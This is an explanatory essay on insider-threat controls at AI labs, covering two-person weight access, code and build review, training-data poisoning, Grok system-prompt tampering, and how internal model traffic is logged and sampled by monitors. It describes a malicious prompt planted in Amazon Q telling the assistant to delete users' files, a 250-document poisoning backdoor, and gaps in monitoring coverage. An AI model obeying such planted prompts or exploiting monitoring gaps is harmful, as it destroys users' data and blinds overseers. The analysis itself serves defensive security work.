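Anthropic called the change a minor revision. Critics disagreed, first pointing out that the company had not said how many employees had access to "systems that process model weights", or what the phrase covered. If it covered everyone who worked with the weights other than through a restricted interface, it could include a large share of the technical staff.

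Critics also questioned the reasons. They argued that a thief might want the model for its commercial value and then sell or leak it, which would still put an unguarded copy in many hands. A model that can do a junior researcher's work could also speed up research by a rival or a hostile state, so its theft would matter even if it never sabotaged anything. They added that ASL-3 would have to protect every model up to the next threshold, including ones far more capable than Claude Opus 4.

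Because of the timing, some critics also wondered whether Anthropic's controls had met the new standard but not the old one. They had no direct evidence and acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. Outsiders could not settle the matter because they could not inspect the controls.

Anthropic still promised protection against criminal groups, which often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. Critics doubted that it could keep that promise without also being secure against its own employees. Much of this objection is right, since a system that receives the correct key and password cannot distinguish an engineer from someone using her account. However, a real insider knows which justifications sound normal and which colleague approves requests without reading them, and a hijacker usually does not.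 A company could reasonably expect two-person approval to stop most hijackers and still doubt that it would stop an insider.

### Do a cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

A second dispute began because Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. One critic argued that a corporate spying team at one of these companies, with an executive's support, could get hold of the machines and extract the weights. Since Anthropic had promised to resist corporate spies, he concluded the company was probably breaking its own policy.

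Anthropic staff replied publicly that this threat was outside the policy's scope after the May 2025 change, because people at a cloud provider could count as insiders. The critic said everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. On that reading, he would have expected the policy to exclude 50 to 100 people, while the broader reading might exclude 2,000 to 3,000. One of the Anthropic employees doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights. He later said he had associated "sophisticated insiders" with authorised access and did not know why the policy was worded more broadly.

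This difference in size is why an exclusion needs a precise boundary. At the earlier illustrative rate of one dishonest person per thousand each year, a group of 100 has a 9.5% chance of including at least one, and a group of 2,500 has a 92% chance. Most of those people could not extract the weights even if they tried, so these figures do not measure the risk of theft.

The two sides also disagreed about what someone with physical access to the hardware could do. A defender of the cloud providers said that Amazon designs its servers so that none of its staff can read a customer's data, and that an outside security firm had checked the design. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including insider-threat protections and approval for access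 to deployed models. An approval system run by the host protects Anthropic from one dishonest technician, but much less from a theft ordered by the host's managers, because they can give orders to both people in the approval process.

### Nuclear weapons: two people who understand the task

The armed forces have relied on a second person for much longer. For work on nuclear weapons, the US Defense Department requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task. Missile crews follow a related rule for launches, in which two officers must turn keys at switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

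The second person is useful only if each person can detect the other's wrong act. Suppose a technician is repairing a weapon while a guard watches. If the guard does not know the procedure, the technician can disable a safety device in full view and call it routine. The guard could later testify about who was in the room, but could not have prevented the act. Both people must therefore know the task and the safety rules. The military also screens them and keeps watching for signs of unreliability, because the arrangement depends on at least one of them being reliable.

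Anthropic's published procedure is much looser than the nuclear two-person rule. That rule keeps both people together until the work is finished, whereas an approver at an AI company can authorise eight hours of access and then leave. The nuclear rule also requires the second person to be competent, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that an approver must understand the work the requester plans to do.

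A company could come closer to the nuclear rule by having the requester write out the commands in advance and a qualified colleague check them. The system would then run only those commands. If the requester can't write the commands in advance, the colleague could watch the session and confirm each command that reads or copies the weights.

Either method would take a lot of expensive staff time. Watching 30 such sessions a week, each four hours long, would take 120 hours, or the full working week of three engineers. Research also involves more improvisation than weapon maintenance, which follows fixed checklists. A sensible compromise would be to closely supervise only actions that could move the weights, and to run ordinary experiments through interfaces that cannot copy the weights.

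### The NSA after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. Because administrators maintain the computers that store other people's secrets, they often have wider access than their own work with those secrets would justify. After the leak, the NSA tried to introduce a two-person rule quickly.

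That June the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for system administrators. He later said the agency would also cut the number of administrators by about 90%. These measures, adding a second person and shrinking the group, are the two ways of reducing risk in the earlier arithmetic.

According to an NSA memorandum to Congress in February 2014, a civilian employee had typed his password at Snowden's computer, and Snowden had captured it and used it to reach material he could not open himself. Snowden had already denied stealing passwords. If the agency's account is correct, a rule that merely required two sets of credentials could have failed, because Snowden would have held both. A physical key that stays with its owner makes this harder, though a colleague can still be persuaded to plug it in.

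In an August 2016 audit of the reforms, the Defense Department's inspector general examined seven measures concerning people with privileged access. The audit found that the agency had only partly implemented two-person controls over its data centres and machine rooms. Staff did not consistently secure the server racks, and the agency lacked guidance on managing the keys. An unlocked rack lets one person inside the room work on a server alone, even if the room requires two people to enter.

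The agency had also not effectively reduced the number of privileged users or of people authorised to transfer data, and it had not fully installed the technology meant to oversee what privileged users did. These failures remained three years after one of the most damaging leaks in its history, even though the agency had a large security budget and a strong reason to act. An AI company that has recently announced a two-person rule should therefore expect an auditor to find gaps in it.

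The audit measured whether the agency had carried out its plans, but not whether the completed parts prevented any leaks. The same month, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another contractor, who later pleaded guilty to retaining secret defence information. He had taken classified material home over roughly two decades, including the years after Alexander's announcement. A two-person rule for administrators does little to stop a person from removing documents that his ordinary work allows him to read.

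### What approval for the weights cannot guard

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI computing systems, including the design of its specialised chips and the software that lets thousands of chips work together on one model. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

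Ding's job gave him legitimate access to the information. Prosecutors said that he copied text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account on Google's own cloud service. He did this over about a year, beginning in 2022, while developing ties with technology companies in China. Converting the files helped him avoid immediate detection.

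A two-person rule for model weights would not have applied to any of these steps. Google could have required approval each time an engineer opened a sensitive design document, but engineers may read dozens of documents a day. Approvers who face that many routine requests will soon stop reading them. Monitoring bulk copying from work laptops would probably have been a better defence.

Ding's colleagues did not reliably notice what he was doing. According to prosecutors, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, to make it appear that he was at work. A second person can help an insider without knowing what the favour is for, and a colleague could approve a request in the same way if he thinks he is only saving a friend some paperwork.

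Research ideas are even harder to protect because, as RAND noted, a short conversation can reveal them. Two-person approval cannot prevent this, so the risk depends largely on how many people know the idea. At the same illustrative rate of dishonesty, the chance that at least one researcher leaks an idea within a year is 3.9% if 40 researchers know it and 1.0% if ten do.

The main alternative is to divide research into compartments, so that each person learns only what their work requires. Anthropic's October 2024 plan included several clearance levels and separate permissions for training techniques and for training-run settings. Compartments hinder research, because people often solve problems by hearing about work outside their own project. They can also weaken two-person approval, because they leave fewer people qualified to judge a request.

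## Independent review of changes to code, training and system prompts

An insider who cannot copy a model may still be able to change it or the software around it. For example, an engineer editing the program that passes users' questions to a model could add a line that sends copies of some conversations to her own server. Normally, a colleague reviews her code before it goes into the company's shared code. A build system then converts the shared code into a finished program and signs it, so that others can check where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. A release system then starts the program on the live servers.

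A reviewer sees only the code that an engineer submits. If the engineer also controls a step after the review, she can submit harmless code and run something else.

| Step | Power the author should not hold | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Approving her own change, or editing it after approval | Pass the hidden line as checked |
| Storage | Rewriting the history of changes, or switching off the review rule | Add the line unreviewed and erase the trace |
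| Build | Altering the build server or its settings | Insert the line while the server converts the code |
| Signing | Using the signing key herself | Make a program of her own look official |
| Release | Starting unsigned programs, or changing the rules on what may start | Run a program that skipped every other step |

The people who run these systems need limits too. A build administrator who also holds the signing key could alter any program in the company without changing the shared code.

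### SLSA's rules for code and builds

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open framework that grades how well an organisation protects its software on the way from author to user. SLSA's *Source* sets four levels for source code. At level 1, the organisation keeps its code in a system that tracks versions. Level 2 adds a lasting history of who changed what and when. At level 3, the system enforces the organisation's own rules, such as requiring every change to pass certain tests. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, typically the copy of the code used for releases.

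A trusted person is someone the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The author can count as one of the two trusted people who must agree to a change. If an outsider wrote the change, two trusted people must review it, because the outsider's agreement does not count.

Level 4 approval covers only the final version of the code, so an engineer who edits it after the review needs another one. The approval also covers only one destination, so she cannot use approval for an experimental project to move a change into the live product. The system must clearly show the reviewer what will change if he accepts.

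Under SLSA, an organisation may permanently exempt automated tools called "trusted robots" from review. A common example is a tool that updates outside code to newer versions. SLSA requires that no single person can influence a robot's identity or its code. Otherwise, an engineer who maintained the robot could use it to merge her own changes without review.

Administrators can sometimes delete parts of the history. SLSA allows this only for legal or privacy reasons and recommends, but does not require, that the system block the deletion until a second trusted person agrees. An administrator might also turn off the review rule for an hour, let a change through and turn the rule back on. Under SLSA, the organisation can then claim continuous review only from the first version after the gap.

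SLSA has a separate set of levels for builds. Level 1 requires a record of how the program was built. At level 2, a hosted service builds the program and signs the record, so the author cannot simply write a false one. Level 3 hardens the service so that one build cannot interfere with another and the code being built cannot reach the signing key. The two sets of levels are independent, so a company can have excellent code review and no protection for its builds.

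### Google's check at the moment of release

Google was working on the same problem before SLSA existed and later put key ideas from its own system into the framework. That system checks programs before they run on Borg, the software that manages jobs across Google's data centres. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, says the system is meant to protect the company's software supply chain against insider risk, which includes outsiders using an employee's stolen account.

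Most code requires review by at least one engineer other than its author, and changes to a system require approval from its owners. An isolated build system, which the employees requesting builds cannot alter, then produces the program. It issues a signed certificate listing the source code, outside components and build settings, along with a cryptographic hash of the program.

The decisive check happens when someone tries to start the program. Borg's central controller issues the credentials needed to reach user data only if the program meets a written policy for that service. By default, the policy requires that the code came from the shared repository and that Google can trace the program back to it. The controller applies this check even if the person starting the program is authorized to run the service. An engineer can still write a program that copies conversations, but it won't receive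 the credentials to read them without an accepted certificate.

Two details matter for AI companies. Settings supplied at launch go through the same review as code, so nobody can get a harmless program approved and then give it harmful instructions. The policy is also code, and changing it requires review, because otherwise an engineer could relax the policy and then release a program it would have blocked.

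During an outage, a developer can still override the check to run unreviewed code. She must give a reason, and the system saves a copy of what she ran and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service. A daily check also looks for programs that break their policies. These compensating controls make an override hard to hide, but a program that copies private conversations could finish within minutes. Google also allows rare, approved exceptions, and it often lacks equivalent review for code that outside developers wrote.

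Google's 2019 announcement of the system, *Protecting programmatic access to user*, credited it with reducing insider risk but gave no figures for incidents before and after it was introduced. Google has shown that a very large company can run such checks on ordinary software every day, but nobody outside Google can tell how many insiders they have stopped.

### Three attacks that went around the reviewer

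In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had altered Orion, a network-management product that the US company SolarWinds sold to businesses and government agencies. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders had placed malicious software on the server that built Orion. During a build, this software swapped in an altered source file containing a hidden way into customers' systems, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the altered build as usual, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded it.

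Reviewers could not have caught this, because the code they had approved never changed. The signature did not reveal the alteration either, since it showed only that the program came from SolarWinds' own build system. Anyone who controlled that system could alter the program and still get it signed.

The remedy is to separate machines as well as people. If a second team builds the same code on separate equipment, the two programs should match exactly, and an intruder would have to take over both systems to hide a change. After the attack, SolarWinds announced that it would build its software through several independent pipelines and compare the results. The comparison works only if the same code always produces the same program, which takes effort because build tools often insert details such as the time of the build.

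XZ Utils, a free data-compression tool included in many versions of Linux, was vulnerable in a different way because one volunteer maintained it largely alone. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, which many investigators believe belonged to the same operation, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed him to share control. By 2023 Jia Tan could add code to the project and publish releases.

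In early 2024 Jia Tan published two versions of XZ Utils containing a backdoor into some Linux systems. Part of the malicious code was disguised as test data. The instructions that activated it were in the release files but not in the public source code, so someone who read only the source code would have missed them. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor that March after noticing that remote logins took about half a second too long. Most widely used versions of Linux had not yet adopted the altered releases.

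Jia Tan could write a change, accept it and publish the result. A rule requiring two trusted people would have made this harder, and a release system that built only from the public code would have left out the activating instructions. But the attacker had spent more than two years earning trust and apparently had other false identities, one of which might eventually have become the second trusted person. An AI company can check that two accounts belong to two real employees, but it can't do the same for contributors to the many volunteer projects it relies on.

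In July 2025 an attacker added a malicious prompt to the source code of an extension for Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. Programmers had installed the extension in a popular code editor nearly a million times. The prompt told the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. To add it, the attacker used an access token with excessive permissions, obtained from the extension's automated build process. Amazon's release process then automatically included the prompt in the next version. Amazon said a syntax error had prevented the malicious code from running and that no customer resources were affected.

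A token meant for building software should not have been able to change the source. The release process should also have rejected any change without proof that two trusted people had agreed to it. A reviewer would probably have understood the dangerous part at once, since it was a few sentences of plain English, but the change did not need a reviewer's approval.

### Training runs and training data

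In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for interfering with model training. By then, dramatic accounts of the incident were circulating. Rogelberg's (2024) headline for *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* put the damage at $10 million. Online rumours claimed that the interference had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors, the chips used for training. *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* (Lv) reported rumoured losses in the tens of millions.

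ByteDance disputed this, saying the interference had not affected online operations or other commercial projects, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). In November the company sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus expenses and a public apology. It alleged that the intern had tampered with a research project in June and July because they were unhappy with how resources were allocated, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Mo and Goh (2024) reported that an internal memo described code manipulation and unauthorised modifications, and that ByteDance considered the rumoured losses "seriously exaggerated". The company had an interest in playing down the incident, but the rumours were no better as evidence.

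These are one side's allegations, and they leave out which permissions the intern used. An industry insider told Lv that the company had lacked "permission isolation", meaning limits that stop one person from accessing other people's work. If the allegations are right, the intern could change something that colleagues' training jobs relied on without their agreement. One rumour held that the malicious code arrived through the model-hosting site Hugging Face. If so, a rule requiring review of the team's own code might not have covered it.

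Sabotage of a training run is also easy to mistake for an accidental failure. Runs often fail because of a faulty chip or a poorly chosen setting, and researchers may spend weeks looking for an innocent cause. A record of every change to a run, stored where the people working on the run cannot edit it, would shorten that search.

However, requiring a colleague's approval before every experiment would be very slow, because a researcher may try twenty versions of a training program in a day and discard nineteen. Google considers human review before deployment a poor fit for the iterative development of machine-learning code, which is much of what an AI company does, and uses alternative controls for it.

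A sensible rule would let researchers change their own experiments freely but require approval for changes to anything that other people's runs depend on. A company could also require a second person to approve the code and settings for a new model's main training run, both at the start and whenever they change during the run, which may last for months. An intern with a grievance could then ruin only their own experiments.

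Training data is harder to review because nobody can read it all. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a chosen phrase. The number barely changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones were trained on far more text. The experiments don't establish whether 250 documents could plant a more dangerous behaviour or affect today's largest models.

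Suppose a saboteur hides 250 documents among 100 million, and a reviewer reads 10,000 chosen at random:

P(reviewer sees at least one) = 1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^10,000 = 2.5%

To have an even chance of seeing one, the reviewer would need to read about 277,000 documents. He might not recognise it even then.

The company therefore has to control how data gets into the collection. A second person can check the source of each new batch and the program that processed it. The company can then record a hash of the approved collection and have the training system reject any other version. This would stop an employee from adding documents after approval, but it would not catch poisoned documents that were already in a public source.

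### The unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt

A system prompt is much easier to review because it is usually short and in ordinary language, and a colleague needs no special training to spot a suspicious instruction. Even so, the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was changed without authorisation twice within three months.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the change after users noticed it.

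Babuschkin's explanation focused on the employee, but xAI had chosen to give that employee the access to both write an instruction and release it to every user. The company also relied on its users to detect the change.

On 14 May, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, someone altered the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced a statement in which the company admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". So xAI had a review rule by May, but at least one person could release a prompt without following it. xAI did not name that person or explain how they avoided review, so outsiders could not tell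 whether the cause was a technical gap, an emergency route or a senior employee's authority.

xAI announced three fixes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Only the additional checks would separate the power to write a prompt from the power to release it, and xAI gave no details of them. Publication and monitoring help people notice a bad prompt after users have started receiving its answers.

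Publishing system prompts is also a useful safeguard only if the published prompt is the one in use. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed an instruction that told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Simon Willison, a software developer, found that this text did not appear in the history of the published prompts. He said xAI was updating them by hand and recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it went live. By November, the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed published prompts for several versions of Grok and noted that xAI had committed to keeping them up to date. It found no such transparency for the leading models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

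Google's treatment of launch settings suggests a stronger fix. The live servers could calculate each prompt's hash and load the prompt only if a second person had approved one with the same hash. An employee who bypassed the review tool would then be unable to get an unapproved prompt loaded. The same step could publish the prompt, so that the public copy always matched the live one.

### Sensitive code at Anthropic and OpenAI

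Anthropic tightened its code review as part of its May 2025 protections, alongside the two-person rule for access to weights. The new measures cover code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes and a cryptographic signature on each one, which makes it harder to submit code under a colleague's name. It has also assigned teams to own the most critical parts of the code. Its build pipeline checks signatures using the SLSA framework, though the company did not say which SLSA level it had reached.

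Anthropic uses its model Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that review doesn't slow its engineers down. Claude also speeds up the second review of small updates to code that a reviewer has already approved. This second review needs particular care because an insider could get clean code approved and then add a harmful line as a minor correction. SLSA's rule about the final version is meant to prevent this. Anthropic describes Claude as adding to human review but does not say whether a person must still approve each small update.

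OpenAI's June 2024 account covers the code its infrastructure teams use to build and run research systems. Several people must approve code before it joins the branch OpenAI deploys from. The company also restricts who can create or start the automated pipelines and who can access the machines that run them, which addresses the kind of weakness SolarWinds had. Automated checks restore the expected configuration, usually several times a day, so a manual change to a live system should not last long.

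Neither company's account extends these rules to training data or system prompts.

### How often reviewers catch bad changes

All of these systems rely on the reviewer noticing something wrong. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known security flaws. The developers found 2.33 flaws each on average, and none found all seven. More experienced developers did not reliably do better.

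Later experiments help explain such results. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 participants a code change containing a common and well-understood flaw. Even after the researchers warned them the code had a vulnerability, 60 could not find it. In *Less Is More* (2022), Braz and other colleagues tested 150 developers and estimated that asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a flaw. Giving them a detailed security checklist as well did not significantly improve the result. Reviewers evidently miss many flaws because they are checking for other things, such as whether the code works or is easy to read.

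Two-person approval is much less effective if reviewers miss two-thirds of bad changes, as in the 2013 study. In the earlier example of 200 staff, the yearly chance of misuse would fall from 18.1% to 12.7%, rather than to 1.7%.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. The flaws in these studies were ordinary mistakes, whereas a saboteur would try to disguise her work, so reviewers might miss more. But a colleague who knows the code can ask why a change is necessary, which participants in an experiment cannot do.

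Direct tests of review with deliberately bad code are rare, partly because they involve deceiving the reviewers. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent a few flawed changes to the developers of Linux under false names. They argued that attackers could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software this way. After the experiment caused an outcry, a Linux Foundation advisory board examined the submissions and reported that the developers had rejected or ignored every invalid one. The experiment involved too few changes to give a reliable catch rate. Ignoring a submission is also different from detecting its flaw, and reviewers at a company would find it much harder to ignore a colleague's change than a stranger's.

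The evidence that review reduces ordinary faults is better. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) studied three large open-source projects and estimated that components with little participation in reviews could have up to five more faults after release. Careful review therefore benefits even a company with no dishonest employees, which makes the expense easier to justify.

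### The cost of outside approval

The main objection to adding approvals comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme on software teams that Google now runs. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim analysed more than 23,000 survey responses. Teams that needed approval from a manager or committee outside the team delivered changes more slowly, released less often and took longer to recover from outages. External approval had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. They concluded that external approval was worse than having no approval process at all. DORA's 2019 report found that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers.

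This is probably because outside approvers often know too little about the changes they review. A committee that meets once a week may see only a one-sentence summary of each change. It can delay the engineer who wants to copy conversations, but it is very unlikely to find her hidden line.

Forsgren and her coauthors proposed that someone other than the author, who could be on the same team, should review each change before or immediately after it enters the shared code. Changes should then reach live systems only through an automated pipeline that tests them and rejects bad ones. This still separates duties, because the author can't approve her own code or put it on a server by hand. For sensitive systems, though, the review has to come before the release. If someone reviews a system prompt an hour after it goes live, users have already been receiving its answers for an hour.

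Peer review can also be quick. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) studied nine million reviewed changes at Google and found that the median review took less than four hours from start to finish. Most changes were small and had a single reviewer.

DORA's findings are also limited as evidence about insiders. They come from staff reports about their own organisations, and an organisation may introduce outside approval because its changes keep failing. More importantly, the failures in the surveys were mostly accidents such as outages and faulty releases. Successful sabotage would not appear in the surveys, so they cannot show whether outside approval prevents it.

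For most changes, a teammate is the better reviewer, because knowing the code matters more than the greater risk of collusion. A company could reserve a second reviewer, from outside the team, for the few changes that could disable its other protections, such as edits to the logs, the signing system, the release policy or the main training run. That reviewer should be an engineer who can read the code rather than a committee. If 1,000 changes a week include ten of this kind, and each takes an hour to review, the second reviews take ten hours of an engineer's time and don't slow the other 990 changes.

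## Keeping those who use models apart from those who keep the records

Banks do not let the people who trade also confirm and record their trades. After a trader in the front office agrees a deal, staff in a separate back office check the terms with the other party, enter the deal in the bank's books and arrange payment. If the trader has invented the deal or lied about the price, the other party's account will not match the trader's.

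AI companies need a similar separation between the people who use models and the people who keep records of that use. Approvals for weights and reviews of code will not stop an employee from getting forbidden help from an unrestricted model, so the company has to rely on a record that the employee cannot edit.

### Nick Leeson's two jobs at Barings

In 1992 the British bank Barings sent Nick Leeson to Singapore, where he came to run both its trading on the local futures exchange and the back office that settled those trades. That July he opened an account numbered 88888, supposedly for correcting small errors, and began hiding losses in it.

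The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision, which investigated the collapse, reported in July 1995 that Leeson had a computer consultant remove account 88888 from nearly all the reports sent to London. It also found that he recorded transfers between accounts at false prices, which pushed losses into that account and made his official trading look profitable. A separate settlement manager could have refused to make these entries, but Leeson's settlement staff worked for him.

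The hidden loss was £2 million at the end of 1992, £23 million a year later and £208 million by the end of 1994. Leeson then bet heavily that Japanese share prices would rise, but they fell. By 27 February 1995 the loss had reached £827 million, more than the bank's capital, and the Dutch bank ING bought Barings for £1.

Barings had received warnings. In March 1992, a senior manager in the region told the London office that the bank was at risk of setting up a disastrous structure. In the summer of 1994, internal auditors pointed out that Leeson could start a transaction and have it settled and recorded on his own instructions. They recommended taking several back-office duties away from him, but Barings had not properly done so by the time it failed. In January 1995, the Singapore exchange asked the local office about account 88888. The outside auditors queried a missing £50 million that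 same month, and Leeson satisfied them with forged documents, one of which had a header showing it came from his home fax machine.

The bank's London office also had evidence outside Leeson's control. It had sent more than £700 million to Singapore to cover deposits on his trades without properly checking which trades or clients the money was for. The Board blamed "a failure of management and other internal controls of the most basic kind". Inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance minister were harsher, concluding that the bank's management knew or should have known about the account.

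### How Jérôme Kerviel got past a separate back office

The French bank Société Générale kept trading separate from record-keeping. Jérôme Kerviel joined its middle office, which supports and checks traders, in 2000 and became a trader in 2005. As a trader, he had no authority over the bank's records, but he knew how his former colleagues checked them.

Kerviel made huge unauthorised bets on share indexes and entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction. The bank mostly monitored net risk, which therefore seemed small. The back office would have discovered a fictitious trade when trying to confirm it with the other party, so Kerviel chose kinds of trade that did not need confirming for some time, cancelled them before anyone checked, and entered new ones. When staff asked questions, he invented explanations and sometimes forged emails to support them.

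By January 2008 his positions had reached about €50 billion. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing them, or €4.9 billion after counting the profit of about €1.5 billion that he had made in 2007 and hidden.

That May, the bank's internal inspectors reported that control staff had generally followed their procedures. The inspectors also counted more than 70 alerts over about 18 months. Typically, someone noticed an anomaly, asked Kerviel about it, accepted his answer or correction and closed the matter. Procedures did not require staff to ask why one trader caused so many anomalies. When the derivatives exchange Eurex questioned his trading in November 2007, the bank relied on what he said in its reply.

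Kerviel has always said his managers knew what he was doing. French courts convicted him, but in 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because of the bank's own failings.

Leeson controlled the records himself. Kerviel didn't, but the Société Générale staff who did accepted his explanations. An AI company can repeat their mistake if a reviewer finds an odd conversation with an unrestricted model and simply asks the employee to explain it. The reviewer should instead check the conversation against something the employee did not write, such as the test plan that someone else approved.

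### Four powers over an unrestricted model

Suppose a tester wants to find out how much an unrestricted model could help someone make a toxin. A manager outside the project should give her permission to run it for that project only and for a limited time. A separate safeguards team should then change the model's settings, because if she could change them herself, she could do so again later for a private purpose.

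The company's servers, rather than the user's computer, should write the log and immediately send it to storage that security staff control. Those staff should not be able to run the unrestricted model, because otherwise they would, like Leeson, control the records of their own activity. Someone from another group should read the log and compare the user's questions with the approved project.

Permission can also be limited to particular uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 has weaker safeguards and is only for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic relaxes the biology safeguards through one verification programme and plans to relax the cybersecurity safeguards through another, so a vetted biologist need not also be given help with hacking. During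 training there is also a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards.

Logs of such work are dangerous in themselves. The tester's log will contain whatever the model told her about toxins, so anyone who can read it gets that information without running the model. Software can search the logs first and show people only the suspicious sessions. The company should also record who opens each session's log.

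Finally, logging should continue when a safeguard is turned off. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, its second periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, disclosed a case in which it did not. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers give feedback on Claude. The failure lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 people. A single setting, intended for internal use, had disabled both the blocking and the logging of what the filters flagged.

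Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. It used a Claude model to search them, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which workers tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But if the setting had turned off only the blocking, reviewers could have seen the flags as they arose rather than up to eleven months later.

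### How much of the record anyone checks

Storing logs is much easier than reading them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report, lists how much internal use of Claude the company's monitors, which are also Claude models, examined afterward. After further filtering, they pass about 50 sessions a week to human reviewers.

The right-hand column below is an illustration. If a monitor examines a randomly chosen share *s* of requests, and an employee misuses a model over 100 requests, the chance that the monitor examines at least one is:

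P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − s)¹⁰⁰

| Internal traffic | Share examined | Chance of examining at least one of 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning, from common agent tools | All | 100% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% | Over 99.9% |
| Model's reasoning, where there are signs of tool use | 5% | 99.4% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 18.1% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 2.0% |

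An employee who asks questions in an ordinary chat would probably fall into the last row. Even when the monitor examines a request, it may not detect the misuse. The human reviewers are researchers who study how to control AI systems, which suggests that they mainly look for misbehaviour by models rather than by colleagues.

Whether such sampling is good enough depends partly on how many requests a dangerous project takes. Anthropic thinks that serious help with a biological weapon would require repeated conversations over weeks, which would give a monitor many chances to notice. The commentator thezvi (2026) disagreed in *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single conversation could solve. If he is right, examining 0.02% of chats would almost certainly miss that conversation.

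ai.rud.is also noted Anthropic's admission that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, which the company described only in an unpublished version. A staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March 2026. They found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

Anthropic's plan to have central records of its critical development work by 1 January 2027 would address much of this. The company calls the goal "eyes on everything" and also wants the records to reveal any manipulation of training. When Anthropic updated its roadmap on 19 October 2026, it announced that it had finished another goal early. It kept this one on the list but reported no progress on it.

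The same update did report that Anthropic has taken the related step of digitally signing all text passing to and from its models internally, which should make later changes easier to detect. The signatures had already revealed one harmless fault.

Anthropic has not published who will read the central records or who can exempt someone from being recorded. If research leaders can exempt their own teams, the system will have the same weakness as Barings' reports to London. A central archive would also bring together research secrets that the company otherwise tries to keep separate, so the people who can read it would be attractive targets for spies.

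All full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap, including details of current protections that Anthropic withholds from the public. This lets staff hold the company to its promises, but it also gives a dishonest employee some of the kind of knowledge that helped Kerviel. The monitoring should therefore work even on people who know how it operates. Random selection helps, because an employee who knows the sampling rate still can't tell which sessions the monitor will examine.

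### A contractor's way into Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. Members of a private online forum were using it the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

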